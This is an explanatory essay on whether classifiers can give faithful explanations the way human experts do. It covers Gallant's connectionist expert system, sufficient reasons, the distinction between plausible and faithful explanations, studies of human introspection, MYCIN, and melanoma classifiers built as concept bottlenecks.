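# Can Learned Classifiers Explain Themselves as Human Experts Do?

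## What it means for a classifier to explain itself

A classifier assigns inputs to categories using a rule fitted to examples, such as a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous. During training, the program adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers match the examples, and it comes to treat some inputs alike. Such a grouping is a learned category. Nobody specified it, and people may have no word for it. A classifier explains itself when it produces sentences about its categories or decisions. Much of the difficulty in this subject arises because those sentences can easily sound right without being true of the system.

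### Gallant's network

Hand-written expert systems could justify a conclusion by printing the rules they had used. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected this to make experts more willing to accept a program's advice. In the mid-1980s Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, built what he called a connectionist expert system, using the term of the time for networks of simple linked units. Its knowledge was a table of whole numbers, called weights, which a training program had fitted to examples. The system also justified its conclusions with IF-THEN rules, which Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, called odd because its knowledge base contained no such rules.

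The test case in that paper is an imaginary lemonade factory with eight gauges, each wrong between 5% and 25% of the time, and nine possible states (eight faults and normal running). After 10,000 rounds of training on noisy examples, the network named the right state about 810 times in 1,000. Always naming the most common state would have been right 513 times. The network learned to report a "problem with hydrogen supply" even when both hydrogen gauges read normal, provided the other readings fit the pattern. Gallant had also made detecting a hydrogen fault count 20 times as much as recognising normal running, and he noted that a high enough setting would make the system report that fault every time. The category therefore reflects both the evidence and the seriousness of a mistake, which its label doesn't show.

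Gallant, in *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, a patent application from 1985, set out how the program reasons from its weights:

1. It codes each input as +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. For each possible conclusion it multiplies the inputs by their weights and adds the products, together with a constant called the bias. A total above zero makes the conclusion true, and a total below zero makes it false.
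2. When some inputs are missing, it computes the total from the known ones and compares the size of that total with the summed sizes of the weights on the unknown ones. If the known total is larger, no values of the missing inputs could reverse its sign, and the program draws the conclusion at once.
3. One conclusion can be an input to another, as a diagnosis is to a treatment, so after each new conclusion the program goes through the table again.
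4. If it still lacks an answer, it takes the conclusion that looks closest to certain, finds the unknown input with the largest weight there, and asks the user for it.

The comparison in step 2 also determines whether an IF-THEN rule is true of a unit. A rule fixes some inputs and leaves the rest open. It holds when the total from the fixed inputs has the right sign and outweighs everything the open inputs could contribute. *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability* (Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas, 2001) describes a system that relies on the same comparison. To build a short rule for a particular decision, the system keeps the inputs that pushed towards the outcome, then discards those with the smallest weights if the outcome does not need them.

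### A sufficient reason, worked through

Take a single unit with weights 5, 2 and −1, no bias, and inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ coded +1 or −1. Its score is 5x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, and its output is positive when the score is above zero.

Suppose only the first input is known, and it is +1. The known total is 5 and the unknown weights sum to 2 + 1 = 3, so the final score must be between 2 and 8. The output is positive whatever the other inputs are, which makes the first input alone a sufficient reason for the decision. Now suppose only the second input is known, and it is also +1. The known total is 2 and the unknown weights sum to 6, so the score could be anywhere from −4 to 8 and the output is still undetermined. Gallant's program would prompt for the first input next. If that input were −1, the known total would fall to −3 with an unknown weight of only 1 remaining, so the output would be negative despite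 the second input.

In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020), Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues used an exact version of this idea, which they called a sufficient reason. It is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and that loses this guarantee if any value is removed. They proved that a shortest sufficient reason is easy to find for classifiers that add up contributions from their inputs. The procedure computes how far the score would drop if each input took its least favourable value. It then fixes the inputs in order, largest drop first, until the score stays positive with every other input at its worst. If all three inputs of the example unit are +1, the score is 6 and the possible drops are 10, 4 and 0. Fixing the first input leaves a worst-case score of 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, so the procedure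 stops after one step.

A decision can have several sufficient reasons. With weights 2, 2 and 2 and all three inputs at +1, any two of the inputs guarantee a positive output. This gives three correct rules of equal length, so someone who reports only one is telling the truth but has chosen that rule over two others.

### Plausible and faithful

Suppose the 5, 2, −1 unit classifies medical scans. The first input records a marker that one hospital prints on its images, the second a real symptom of the disease, and the third a minor measurement. Training could produce weights like these if that hospital treated most of the sick patients in the examples. For a scan with all three inputs at +1, the output is "disease" and the attached explanation is "The scan shows the symptom."

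This explanation is expert-like because it cites what a trained practitioner would cite, in the practitioner's vocabulary. The symptom it cites is present, but reversing it only lowers the score from 6 to 2 and doesn't change the output, whereas reversing the marker instead lowers the score to −4 and flips the output. In fact, the marker determines the output in all eight combinations of inputs.

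In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers to distinguish two properties that much of the literature had conflated. An explanation is plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the decision. The sentence about the symptom is plausible but unfaithful. A sentence about the marker would be faithful, and a doctor needs to hear it precisely because the marker is a terrible reason for a diagnosis. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think this may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, on the ground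 that persuasion is an aim of whoever explains.

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human ratings of explanations can measure only plausibility, not faithfulness, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they see no guarantee that a text generator trained to imitate human-written explanations will produce faithful ones. Their argument does not apply to experiments, since anyone can reverse the marker and look at the output.

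They also object to calling an explanation simply "faithful" or "unfaithful", and would rather ask how faithful it is and for which inputs. Any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. The hospital unit gives their view some support, because the symptom raised the score but did not decide the case. However, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, researchers still assess faithfulness through indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one model or task to another.

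### Why deep networks are harder

Gallant's comparison works because each input adds its own separate term to the score, so the worst case for one input does not depend on the others. A deep network has many layers of units, each working on the previous layer's output, so the effect of one pixel depends on a great many others, and the worst cases can no longer be worked out separately and summed. Even if someone computed an exact sufficient reason, it might be a list of several thousand pixel values, which would be perfectly faithful to the network but useless to a doctor.

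The units in the middle of a network also make explanation harder. In Gallant's patent, a person names these units in advance, so rules can use the names. One unit stands for a made-up condition called "inflamed plethorus", which depends on fever, weight and white cell count and partly determines the choice of drug. In most networks, training alone determines what the middle units respond to. Towell and Shavlik, who extracted rules from networks in the early 1990s, warned that even units named at the start can change meaning so much during training that the extracted rules become hard to follow. They also describe how Saito and Nakano, who had no names for the middle units, wrote rules that went straight from inputs to outputs. Even with at most four conditions per rule, they got more than 400 rules for one of the 23 outputs.

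Part of that bulk comes from the language in which the rules are written. One of Towell and Shavlik's test problems has the category "exactly two of these six properties". Expressing it takes 15 ordinary IF-THEN rules with six conditions each, but only one rule in a language that can specify how many conditions must hold. A better language does not help, however, if the units are the wrong things to describe. Sebastian Thrun pointed out that when a network spreads its representation over many units, a single unit typically does not stand for any clear logical entity.

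Researchers therefore often study patterns across a whole layer. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. It corresponds to a point in a space with one axis for each unit. A feature is a direction in that space that is strongly present for some kinds of input and not for others. Suppose the three inputs in the hospital example are an activation computed by an earlier layer. The direction (5, 2, −1) is then a feature. The score 5x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ measures how strongly it is present, and the score is high for scans with the marker.

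Much of the work on activations uses two tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from them. An intervention changes an internal state directly, so that an observer can see whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. A probe can find information that the classifier's decision does not depend on. For example, a probe for the symptom would work perfectly on the hospital activation, because the second number records the symptom, but an intervention that flips that number would change no decision.

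Observing only inputs and outputs also has a limit, because units that compute differently can give the same outputs. A unit with weights 1, 0 and 0 gives the same output as the hospital unit on all eight inputs, even though the symptom adds nothing to its sum. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. That assumption fails for these two units, since a description of what happens inside one would be false of the other.

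### Five questions for any description

A description of an internal state can fail in several largely unrelated ways. The questions below distinguish these failures and apply equally to a doctor's account of a diagnosis and to a sentence about an activation.

1. *Does the description say correctly when the state occurs?* "This direction is strong when the scan carries the marker" passes. If every marked scan in a collection also shows the symptom and no unmarked scan does, "strong when the symptom is present" passes just as well, so a serious check needs scans in which the two come apart.

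2. *Does changing the state change behaviour as the description predicts?* Here the symptom account fails, for the reason already given. A description can be an excellent guide to when a state occurs and still be wrong about what the state does.

3. *Does the description draw on the state, or only on what anyone could guess from the input?* A language model that saw the scan and the verdict could write "the symptom is present" without any contact with the unit. The relevant standard is privileged access: an advantage that a system has in describing its own states over an outside observer with comparable training and ability. If such an observer does equally well, the system's account of itself may still be correct, but it deserves no extra trust for coming from the inside. Experimenters have begun to run this comparison on language models.

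4. *Does the evidence favour it over rival descriptions?* "The hospital's marker", "a bright rectangle in the corner" and "an image from that hospital's scanner" could fit every scan on file. They make different predictions about a scan from the same machine with the marker cropped out, and until someone tries one, the choice among them is a guess.

5. *Can someone else use it to classify, predict or learn better?* A technician who knows about the marker can predict the unit's output on new scans, and can warn the doctors. Usefulness is no proof of faithfulness, though. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users find the first kind of highlight more convincing, trust the model at the right moments and make better decisions, while the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached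 its answer.

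## How human experts explain categories they learned from examples

People acquire much of their expertise from labelled examples, as classifiers do. A trainee radiologist learns where to look on a mammogram, but cancerous and harmless patterns vary too much and look too alike for exact rules, so the trainee has to study many cases with known outcomes. Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, call this "weakly guided learning". They note that expert radiologists find it almost impossible to state their reasons precisely enough for someone else to reach the same verdict from the same image.

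### Sorting digital embryos

Hegdé and Bart trained their own experts, so they knew exactly what there was to learn. They used "digital embryos", grey computer-generated shapes for which nobody had any vocabulary. They generated 400 at random, worked out the main directions in which the shapes varied, and defined two categories, P and Q, as clusters on a plane formed by two of those directions. Two numbers describing an embryo's shape therefore determine where it lies relative to the categories.

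In each training trial, a participant saw an unlabelled embryo between a labelled P and a labelled Q, assigned it to one of the two categories, and then learned the right answer. Nobody told participants what to look for. They began at chance and needed an average of 19 blocks of 40 trials, spread over about 16 days, to reach the required standard, which corresponds to recognising at least 80% of one category while mistaking no more than 20% of the other for it.

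The trained participants then classified more embryos without feedback and wrote an explanation for every decision. They were told to write explanations that would let a newcomer do the task from the text alone. These experts also rated, from 0 to 100, how fully each explanation accounted for the decision. Four novices later saw the same images with the expert's explanation, the expert's answer, both or neither.

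The novices performed at chance when they saw neither the answers nor the explanations. Explanations alone raised their performance above chance, though Hegdé and Bart call the improvement modest. Answers alone helped more, and adding explanations to them brought no further gain. When the researchers told the same novices that this material came from untrained people, performance fell back to chance, even with the answers on the screen. Much of the benefit evidently depended on trust in the source.

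One of the more successful explanations was "Triangle at the end of the neck vein is shadowy for Q". Novices who read it were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A less successful one ended "Q has harsher shading than P". Every novice who read it answered wrongly, although the expert had classified that embryo correctly and given the explanation full marks. Novices had also rated it 99 out of 100 for being understandable. Explanations that pointed to a particular spot tended to work better than those about the whole object. Neither the experts nor the novices could reliably predict which explanations would help.

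These scores measure an explanation's usefulness but are a poor guide to its faithfulness. In three of the five unsuccessful examples that Hegdé and Bart print, the expert's own answer was wrong. A novice who follows a mistaken expert will also be wrong, so an explanation may score near zero even if it conveyed the expert's reasoning accurately.

The explanations typically gave a location and a comparison, such as "lighter" or "darker", but left out how large a difference had to be and how to weigh one cue against another. Two of the successful explanations seem to contradict each other. One expert wrote that the neck shadow is dark for P and light for Q, and another wrote that the shading around the neck is lighter for P. Both could be true if each expert was describing the labelled examples on the screen at the time, in which case neither described the categories themselves. A further test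 fits this reading: novices still did better than chance when the researchers shuffled the experts' answers, but not when they also shuffled the labels on the examples.

It is unknown whether the experts relied on neck shadows. Hegdé and Bart could have tested this by reshaping only the neck and checking whether the experts changed their answers, but they did not. They also point out that an expert may know the reason for a decision but lack words for it. How well an explanation seems to account for a decision may also depend on the reader's training. After three novices went through the training, they rated the explanations as accounting for the decisions better than before, but no easier to understand as sentences.

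### Chick sexing, where one minute of instruction was enough

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching. Professionals sort about 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each bird for roughly half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. This makes the result in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) more surprising, because the study obtained it with a single sheet of instructions.

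The psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in 18 photographs of chick genitals. He circled a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Carlson had known where to look, but Biederman and Shiffrar worked out the rule by comparing the beads, which were convex in males and flat or concave in females. He agreed when they showed him sketches of the difference. None of the five other professionals they interviewed remembered seeing such a diagram in training, which had consisted of sexing live birds while an expert checked the results.

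People with no experience of chicks classified the 18 photographs with 60.5% accuracy. After they spent about a minute reading where the bead was and what shape to look for, their accuracy rose to 84%. A comparison group that took the test twice without instructions fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. The five professionals scored only 72% on the same photographs, which came from articles about rare and difficult types. With live birds, professionals can vary the pressure on the bead to see its shape better. Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that the people they trained for a minute could match the professionals on the job.

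The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the rule captures what experts respond to. Before instruction, the correlation between the novices' and the professionals' accuracy on each photograph was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. After instruction it was 0.82, so the novices now tended to miss the photographs that the professionals missed. One photograph also provides a natural experiment, because the camera's angle makes a female's concave bead look convex. All five professionals called the bird male.

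This category is easy to put into words because the rule needs only a location and a simple contrast in shape. A convex bump looks convex from almost any angle, and people quickly tell convex from concave or straight from curved. They are slow and inaccurate at judging differences of degree, such as in length or amount of curvature. The embryos differed by degree along two continuous directions, which Hegdé and Bart had picked because they produced subtle differences. Their experts therefore had only words like "lighter" and "harsher" to describe them. Whether an expert can explain a category depends heavily on the category.

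Even the chick rule is incomplete. The instruction sheet summarizes the common part of the skill, and sexers learn the rest through practice. The professionals estimated that they reached 95% accuracy in about two and a half months, but they took two to six years to reach their best, largely because they were learning rare "types". Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that when the bead doesn't indicate the sex, an experienced sexer matches the bird to a remembered type.

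### Observed reasons and inferred ones

Some experts accurately admit that they don't know how they decide, but Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people more often give a reason anyway. On their account, people who explain a judgement usually do not observe its cause. They use theories common in their culture to work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement, and report that. In the best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and virtually everyone denied that position mattered when asked.

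Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, turned this argument into a test. Women read a long application from a candidate for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts from one reader to another:

- whether the candidate was physically attractive
- whether she had superb academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
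- whether the reader expected to meet her

Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the candidate was, and then said how much the facts had influenced each judgement. The researchers measured the true average influence of a fact by comparing the judgements of readers who had seen it with those of readers who had not. Observers who had never seen the application answered general questions, such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

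| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with true influences | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but were very inaccurate about their other judgements. In every case, their reports closely resembled the guesses of observers who had not judged the candidate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description. Even the reports about intelligence fail this test of privileged access, since the observers' guesses correlated with the true influences at 0.98.

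The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. Each correlation compares group averages over five facts, so it cannot show whether any particular reader was right about herself. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article, makes the more basic objection that sceptical readings of the stocking case confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the knit of each pair and liked the last one best, without knowing that its position had made it look better.

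Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept that such participants did no better than observers but blame the questions. They argue that a report is reliable when it concerns information that the person was attending to at the time and still remembers. People asked about something they never attended to can only infer the answer. Someone who merely agrees that they solved a problem by way of subgoals may be guessing. But if they immediately name a particular subgoal, and it fits other evidence of how they reached the solution, their answer is hard to explain unless they remember it. On their account, mental processes also tend to become automatic with repetition and leave few intermediate steps to report, so the practice that improves a chick sexer's judgement may also leave the sexer less able to explain it.

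Better questioning may recover some of what people normally miss. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, started from an effect known as choice blindness. In the original Swedish experiments, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. This is confabulation, a confident and sincere report that does not match the facts. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes later experiments, some by the same Swedish team, that produced similar results with sounds, tastes, smells and moral attitudes.

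Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure with 30 students. After one of the swapped choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes guiding the student back through the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, how, and what happened next, but never why. Students detected 80% of the swaps that followed such an interview and 33% of the others, counting those they identified only at the end of the session. The interviewer knew which photographs were false and could have given hints, although the team checked the transcripts for them. A more serious limitation is that detecting a swap shows that the student remembered the chosen face well, but the student's detailed account of choosing it could still be wrong about what decided the choice.

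The best evidence for privileged access comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting models to the choices, which produces numbers much like those in Gallant's table. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. When the team asked 147 decision scientists and others in the field to predict the result for homes, their average guess was 0.44.

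Morris and colleagues also ran a tougher version of the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had demanded. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately. The participants' own reports were still more accurate, explaining twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' reports for homes and five times as much for films. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the weights into a choice. Between 35% and 47% identified their method fully, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

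These conditions were unusually favourable for self-report, because every attribute had a name and participants were told from the start to notice how they were choosing. An embryo sorter has no names for the relevant shapes, and a chick sexer has only half a second to judge each chick. The results are therefore compatible with Ericsson and Simon's view, and they make it very hard to defend a general claim that people cannot observe their reasons.

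### What MYCIN's explanations lacked

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised doctors on serious bacterial infections, came close to being an expert that could report every step accurately. Its designers had written medical knowledge into several hundred IF-THEN rules. When the program asked for information, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, or HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. The program printed these traces from the rules it was running, so they had to match the rules it used.

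William Clancey tried to use the same rules to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he explained why the rules were not enough. One of them advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule is correct, and MYCIN could apply it perfectly, but it leaves out the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. Unlike a student who has only the trace, a student who knows this can remember the rule more easily and see when to break it, for instance if a child might die without the drug.

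The traces also left out the strategy behind a diagnosis. One of MYCIN's meningitis rules checks whether the patient is over 17 before it checks whether the patient is an alcoholic. Because the program worked through conditions in order, this kept it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. A trace shows the order but doesn't show that the order matters, or that the age condition reflects common sense as much as medicine. MYCIN also worked through general questions, such as whether an infection was bacterial, before particular organisms. Experienced doctors do this on purpose, and students need to learn it. In his later program, NEOMYCIN, Clancey therefore stated the diagnostic strategy separately from the medical facts.

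A doctor may refuse to prescribe tetracycline out of habit, much as MYCIN applied a rule, and recall the drug's effect on teeth only when a student asks. The explanation then justifies the decision well but poorly describes what the doctor was thinking. This is honest if the doctor offers it as a reason why the decision is right, but it is confabulation if the doctor presents it as a memory of the thought that led to the decision. People use "because" for both kinds of explanation, and listeners rarely ask which one the speaker means.

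### The standard that human experts set

The best expert explanations pick out a few considerations, support them with knowledge of the domain, and help a learner judge the next case. They are much less reliable as accounts of how the expert reached the decision. They are most likely to be accurate when the expert paid attention to the considerations and has names for them, and least likely when the judgement is quick and heavily practised. A classifier could therefore explain itself as well as a good human expert and still be wrong about what produced its decision. Anyone who needs a faithful explanation has to hold the classifier to a higher standard than people usually apply to each other.

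## A melanoma classifier trained to give dermatologists' reasons

Dermatologists have names for many of the patterns they look for in a mole, so a network can learn the names along with the diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier to distinguish melanoma, the skin cancer that causes the most deaths, from nevi (harmless moles). It gives its reasons in clinical vocabulary, so its explanations are expert-like by design. Whether they are also faithful depends on how the stated reasons connect to the diagnosis, and the team changed that connection between its two studies.

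### How the network learned the reasons

The team listed ten criteria for melanoma and eight for nevi. The melanoma criteria include grey patterns, white lines, and black dots near the edge of the lesion. Fourteen dermatologists then applied these criteria to 3,611 magnified photographs of 1,981 lesions that biopsies had shown to be melanomas or nevi. For each photograph, they chose the criteria that explained the diagnosis, and they outlined where each one appeared. At least two dermatologists examined every lesion, and the team kept any criterion that any of them had chosen.

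The team told the dermatologists the correct diagnosis so that misdiagnoses would not spoil the data. The annotations therefore justify a known answer rather than record how anyone reached it. Experts often have little insight into their own judgements, so a reliable record of their reasoning might have been impossible to collect anyway.

Chanda and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, to minimise the sum L = L_C + 10 × L_A. The first term, L_C, penalises wrong predictions about which criteria are present. The second, L_A, penalises poor overlap between the regions that the dermatologists outlined and a heat map, which estimates the parts of the image that most influenced each criterion's score. Training therefore pushed the network to identify the criteria from the regions that the dermatologists had outlined.

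The system diagnoses melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria, and nevus otherwise. This fixed rule resembles a checklist that dermatologists already use. The doctor sees the diagnosis, the names of the detected criteria and white outlines on the photograph. A criterion that scores above 0.7 appears as "strong evidence". If no criterion scores above 0.7, the system shows only the highest-scoring one, so a melanoma diagnosis based on two weak criteria may come with a single reason.

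On the test photographs, the classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%. The same kind of network trained only to diagnose reached 80%, so learning to give reasons did not reduce accuracy. The classifier's heat maps were also much more concentrated on the lesion than those of the diagnosis-only network. This matters because rulers and surgical ink, which can mislead a classifier, usually lie on the surrounding skin. However, training had directly rewarded heat maps that matched the dermatologists' outlines, so this concentration is partly a sign that the training worked.

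The team also scrambled the pixels that the heat maps marked as important and measured how much the network's output changed. They call this a measure of faithfulness, but it tests only whether the output depends on the marked location. A network could depend on the outlined patch but respond to something in it other than the named criterion.

The system agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases. Chanda and colleagues, who report strong alignment between the system's reasons and those of clinicians, use a measure that runs from 0, when two lists of criteria share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. Two doctors who each name two criteria and have one in common score 0.5. The average was 0.27 between the system and a clinician and 0.28 between two clinicians, with medians close to zero. Because clinicians' reasons differed so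 much, the system had no single set of expert reasons to copy.

The classifier's most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus was "melanoma simulator", because one doctor who annotated the lesions had chosen that label for most of the nevi. Many clinicians who later used the system disagreed with this reason. It is also a strange reason for a diagnosis, since a clinician must already have decided that a lesion isn't melanoma to say that it imitates one.

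### What doctors gained from the advice and from the reasons

In the reader study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, diagnosed the same lesions in three phases, first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. The phases were at least two weeks apart. Each clinician saw 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, with one repeated to check consistency. The change from the first phase to the second estimates the effect of the AI's diagnosis, and the change from the second to the third estimates what the explanation added.

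The second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed 16 lesions. It had no phase in which they diagnosed without the AI, so it measured only the effect of adding reasons to the AI's advice.

| Study | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with reasons |
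|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| 2025, 76 dermatologists | no such phase | 79.9% | 82.7% |

The figures are average balanced accuracies. In the 2024 study, the AI's advice clearly helped doctors. Their accuracy was a further 0.9 percentage points higher with explanations, but that difference could be due to chance. They could have improved more, since a doctor who accepted every AI diagnosis would have scored about 81%.

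The explanations had a clearer effect on attitudes. Compared with the diagnosis alone, they raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's by 18%. On the ten-point rating scales, the averages rose less than these percentages suggest, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The percentages are probably higher because the team averaged the percentage change for each image, which counts a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only 50%.

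More trust in the AI is useful only when its diagnosis is right. With explanations, clinicians agreed with the AI in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%. The second increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reasons helped clinicians catch mistakes. Clinicians also didn't trust the system less when it reported weaker evidence. When they and the system both diagnosed melanoma, they tended to trust it more if its reasons matched their own, although the correlation was only 0.23. Clinicians seem to have trusted the system more when its reasons were plausible to them, as Jacovi and Goldberg would expect.

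In the 2025 study, explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 points, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The gain was significant among the 51 tracked by webcam but not among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye-tracking device, perhaps because that group was small.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations helped this time. The classifier was more accurate, participants did not have to rate their confidence and trust, and the screen showed only the reason in which the system was most confident. The study cannot separate the effects of these changes. Everyone saw the explanations last, on lesions they had already diagnosed, so some of the gain could also come from practice. The 2024 study used the same order and found little improvement at that step, which suggests that practice alone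 does not explain the result. Showing half of the participants the explanations first would have shown whether practice contributed.

The eye tracker counted fixations, which are brief pauses of the gaze on one spot. Dermatologists made more of them when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed: 19.6 per image versus 14.2 when it gave only a diagnosis, and 22.7 versus 16.7 when it also gave reasons. They evidently looked harder at cases where the AI contradicted them. The higher counts with reasons are unsurprising, because there was more on the screen to look at. Fixations do not show whether a doctor believed or used a reason.

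### Reasons behind a diagnosis and reasons beside it

Programs that write reasons for an image label predate these studies. *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), by Hendricks and colleagues, describes an early one for birds. Its sentence generator received the image and the class label, and training rewarded it for mentioning properties that distinguish that class from others. One explanation mentioned the red spot on the crown of a black and white bird. Such a sentence justifies the label but does not necessarily describe how the classifier chose it, because the generator starts with the label and writes a justification for it.

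A generator of this kind can also mention a feature that is typical of the species but missing from the picture. The follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a critic that scores how well each phrase matches a region of the image. The sentences then describe the bird more accurately, but the critic checks them against the photograph, not the classifier's computation.

A concept bottleneck model uses its reasons to compute the label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and studied it on knee x-rays and bird photographs. One part of the model, g, turns an input x into scores for concepts that people have named, c = g(x). A second part, f, computes the label from those scores alone, y = f(c), so a user can change a score and see how the label changes.

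Suppose a melanoma classifier has three concepts: grey patterns (c₁), white lines (c₂) and blood vessels of several shapes (c₃). Let it compute

f(c) = 2c₁ + 2c₂ + 2c₃ − 3

and diagnose melanoma when the result is above zero. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, this would be the rule that any two criteria mean melanoma.

For one lesion, g produces the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The total is 1.8 + 1.6 + 0.2 − 3 = 0.6, so the diagnosis is melanoma. A dermatologist notices that the "white lines" are only glare from the lens and sets c₂ to 0. The total becomes 1.8 + 0 + 0.2 − 3 = −1.0, and the diagnosis changes to nevus. Setting c₂ to 0 is an intervention in the strict sense, and it shows that the white-lines score was needed for the original diagnosis.

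Now suppose the network instead has separate outputs for the concepts and the diagnosis. Setting c₂ to 0 removes white lines from the list of reasons, but the diagnosis is still melanoma. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting concepts has no effect on the label in such a model.

The two melanoma systems differ in this way. In the 2024 version, the diagnosis follows from counting the detected criteria, so it is a concept bottleneck with a very simple f. For the 2025 version, Chanda and colleagues added a separate output that predicts the diagnosis, which let the network learn from photographs without annotated criteria. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on lesions from the same sources as its training data and 76.9% on lesions from a clinic left out of training. The stated reasons no longer produce the diagnosis. The outputs for the criteria and the diagnosis use the same earlier layers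 and will often agree, but the network could diagnose melanoma without detecting any melanoma criteria.

The study in which explanations significantly improved doctors' accuracy is therefore the one with weaker grounds for calling them faithful. These findings are compatible because an explanation can be useful without being faithful. But the listed criteria give the doctor no privileged access to the network's reasons. A dermatologist who saw the photograph and the diagnosis could write the same kind of list, and fourteen dermatologists had done so to create the training data.

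Even in a true bottleneck, an intervention shows only how the model works. In an example from Koh and colleagues, raising a model's swelling score may well raise its arthritis grade, even though swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it.

Corrections can also make a model more accurate. Koh and colleagues' x-ray model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Replacing just two of its concept scores with radiologists' readings reduced its typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Another version had the same layout, but its training gave little weight to getting the concepts right. Replacing its scores with true values made the grades slightly worse, because the scores no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

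### When a score carries more than its name

This problem is known as leakage. In the example above, two lesions could both score 0.6 for grey patterns and for white lines. Neither has blood vessels of several shapes, but their scores for that criterion are 0.4 and 0.1. The totals are then 0.2 and −0.4, so the classifier diagnoses melanoma only in the first lesion. If the vessel score happens to rise a little when there is surgical ink on the skin, the ink has determined the diagnosis. Yet the list of detected criteria is the same for both lesions and doesn't mention ink.

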